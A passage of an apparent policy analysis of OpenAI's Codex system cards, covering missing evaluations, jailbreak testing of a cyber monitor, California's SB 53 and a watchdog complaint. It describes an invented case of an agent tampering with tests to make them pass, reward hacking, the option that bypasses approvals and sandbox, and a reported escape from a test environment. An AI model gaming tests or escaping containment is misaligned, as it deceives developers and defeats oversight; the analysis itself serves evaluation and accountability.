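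OpenAI could fill most of these gaps with one line per test, such as "0.75 (400 cases, 95% interval 0.71 to 0.79, default system message)", an invented example. OpenAI already knows the number of cases, and publishing it would give attackers nothing useful. There may be good reasons to keep the test cases themselves private, since attackers could study them and developers could train on them.

### Tampering with tests

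The most important missing score is for tampering with tests, because training could encourage it and the product's protections would not catch it. OpenAI trained codex-1 and GPT-5-Codex to run tests repeatedly until they passed, and a model can make tests pass dishonestly.

In an invented example, a function calculates delivery charges. The correct charge in a test is €12 for an order of three parcels, but the function returns €10 because it omits a surcharge. The agent should add the surcharge. It could instead make the terminal show no failures by changing the test's expected value to €10, marking the test to be skipped, or adding a line that returns €12 whenever an order has exactly three parcels.

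None of OpenAI's published evaluations would detect this behaviour. The agent's statement that no tests failed is true, so it isn't a false completion claim. The agent didn't overwrite any of the user's edits, the request was harmless, and no attacker was involved.

The citations OpenAI built into Codex don't help much either, because they point the user to genuine output from a successful run. A developer who reads the test files in the diff would see the changed expectation or the skipped test. The special case for three parcels is harder to spot, because it looks like an ordinary pricing rule.

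The honesty training that OpenAI described in May would not necessarily discourage tampering with tests. It penalised the model for producing results inconsistent with its actions, and an agent that changes a test and openly reports it is being consistent. Changing a test is also sometimes right. For example, if a shop has lowered its delivery prices, a test that expects the old prices is wrong. A fair measurement of tampering would therefore need tasks whose designers know that the test is correct.

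OpenAI already has much of what it would need to check whether its models tamper with visible tests. In one of its capability evaluations, OpenAI asks models to reproduce changes made by its own engineers and grades the result with a hidden test. Because the model never sees the test, the score is fairly well protected from tampering, but it also can't show whether the model would tamper with a test it could see.

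OpenAI could make the test pass rate informative by showing the model half the tests and hiding the rest. If a model passed 95% of the visible tests but only 80% of the hidden ones, some of the gap would come from honest mistakes and some from code written to satisfy particular tests. People would have to read a sample of the rollouts to tell the two apart.

OpenAI checked for cheating on a biology test with web access so that the scores would be valid. A classifier flagged possible cases, and staff reviewed every flagged rollout. OpenAI did not publish how many cases it found.

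By November, OpenAI also had some warning of reward hacking from Apollo's and METR's findings. Neither organisation published a rate for tampering with tests, so it is unknown how often the model does this in ordinary projects.

The next most important gap is that the documents report no repeat of the test for false completion claims, which RL can also reward. Insecure code probably comes third. Developers may encounter it more often than the other two behaviours, but they can check for it with existing security scanners, whichever model wrote the code.

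### OpenAI's reasons for a shorter document

OpenAI argues in part that the parent model's system card covers behaviours the Codex documents do not report. It made this argument explicitly about dangerous capabilities, writing that the extra training data for GPT-5-Codex "emphasizes human-like coding style to enhance usability", but only implied it about honesty.

OpenAI's own results show that further training can change a model considerably, and not only in style. On the four network-attack exercises for which OpenAI published results for both models, GPT-5 passed none and GPT-5-Codex passed two. GPT-5-Codex was still below OpenAI's threshold for high cyber capability, so relying on GPT-5's system card did not lead to a wrong classification.

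A later pair of models differed even more. OpenAI gave several models multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge involved in making biological weapons. GPT-5.2 Thinking refused or gave only a safe partial answer to 30% of them, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The parent model's rate would therefore have been a very poor estimate of the Codex model's. On OpenAI's other biology tests, such responses stayed below 4% for every model, and the card does not explain the difference.

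Most of the important gaps concern coding, which is what OpenAI intends the Codex models for. OpenAI says it doesn't intend them for general chat, which is a sensible reason to run fewer chat tests, yet those are the tests it kept. In November, it wrote that it included them partly "for consistency with our general practice".

The remaining reason is that the product's default settings limit the harm, but users can loosen them. When Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex, it used a Codex option that bypasses both the approvals and the sandbox so that the agent could run unattended. OpenAI put the word "dangerously" in the option's name, which warns developers but won't stop those who are tired of approving commands. Even the strictest sandbox doesn't prevent the agent from writing a misleading report or tampering with a test.

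A better defence of OpenAI is that more testing would have taken staff time and delayed releases. It released eight Codex models in the seven months from May to December 2025. If it had run 20 more tests on each model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the 160 comparisons would have produced about eight false alarms for staff to investigate, even if nothing was wrong with any of the models. For many behaviours, the result would have been close to the parent model's, and the delay would have kept users on an older and possibly less safe model.

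This is a good argument against repeating every test, but a weak one against repeating the few that measure faults the training might encourage, such as false claims of completion, tampering and destructive actions. OpenAI could also publish a card at launch and add results later, as it did with its August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card.

After the November release, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company's recent system cards seemed rushed to him. He hoped its Safety and Security Committee was asking why OpenAI could not wait a few more days for Irregular to try compaction. OpenAI had acknowledged in the card that Irregular did not have time to experiment extensively with the feature, and that the model might have performed better with it.

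Brundage also wanted OpenAI to resume publishing results for helpful-only models, which lack the usual refusal training. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in one biology test, so the test measured its refusals rather than its knowledge.

Both complaints concern dangerous capabilities, which the card covers in the most detail. Willison had made a similar complaint about the lack of detail in the chat tests for GPT-5.1.

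### What the next two Codex cards covered

OpenAI changed the selection again in December 2025 and February 2026.

| Test or outside evaluation | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | GPT-5.2-Codex (December) | GPT-5.3-Codex (February) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content in chat | Yes | Yes | Yes, a subset |
| StrongReject jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Image inputs | Yes | No | No |
| Malicious software: golden set | Yes | No | No |
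| Compliance with the policy on cyber abuse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | No | No |
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's own test of false completion claims | No | No | No |
| Apollo on deception | Yes | No | Yes |
| METR | Yes | No | No |

In December, OpenAI replaced the golden set with a better test, which measures compliance with its policy on cyber abuse. Dropping the prompt injection test is harder to defend, because outside researchers' attacks often succeeded in 2026. OpenAI did not bring back the test for false completion claims in either card.

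In February, OpenAI put most of its effort into cyber misuse, and it reported failures in that area as well as its methods. According to OpenAI, testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the new cyber monitor with universal jailbreaks. They made 21 submissions, 6 of which worked on all the sample requests. Other testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the monitor had missed. They submitted 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132 of them.

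These figures let a reader judge how hard the testers tried and how often they succeeded. The same card does not report a sample size for the destructive-action test.

### What California requires

Until 2026, no California law required OpenAI to publish documents of this kind. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. OpenAI had already published all three documents and the addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex by then.

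California's SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), could apply to a Codex model. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model above this threshold or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

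The law does not define a substantial modification. It requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts as one. A developer therefore has considerable influence over whether a coding variant needs its own report.

Even a mandatory report can leave out nearly everything in the first table. It must give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets these requirements.

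The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A coding agent that accidentally wipes a company's database would not normally meet this definition, and an agent that lies to a developer about a test run clearly would not.

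OpenAI lobbied against California's AI bill in 2025 but asked the state to strengthen the law in August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It wants the law to cover models still in training, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The request followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident had not triggered any disclosure rule. Covering models during training would not by itself require developers to report everyday coding faults.

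### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, once a model reaches high cyber capability. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having reached that level, but according to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

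OpenAI said the group had misread the framework and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. In the card, OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI maintains that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts.

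Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which may choose their own safety plans and change them as needed, as long as they follow the plans and are honest about them.

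OpenAI's defence depends on long-range autonomy, though the complaint isn't about missing tests of everyday coding. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it has no robust evaluation of long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks in a command-line terminal.

Other evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in its network-attack exercises suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, tested the model and saw it make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. A model can improve at long tasks and still fall short of the autonomy OpenAI has in mind, but OpenAI has not published a threshold for deciding whether this one does.

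If the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI's monitoring of how its staff use Codex would not have been enough. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring happens after the fact and so does not prevent harm in the way the company's framework would require for risks from internal use.

California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Nolan reported that the total could still reach millions, depending on how serious a violation was and how long it lasted. The Attorney General's office told her it could not confirm or deny an investigation.
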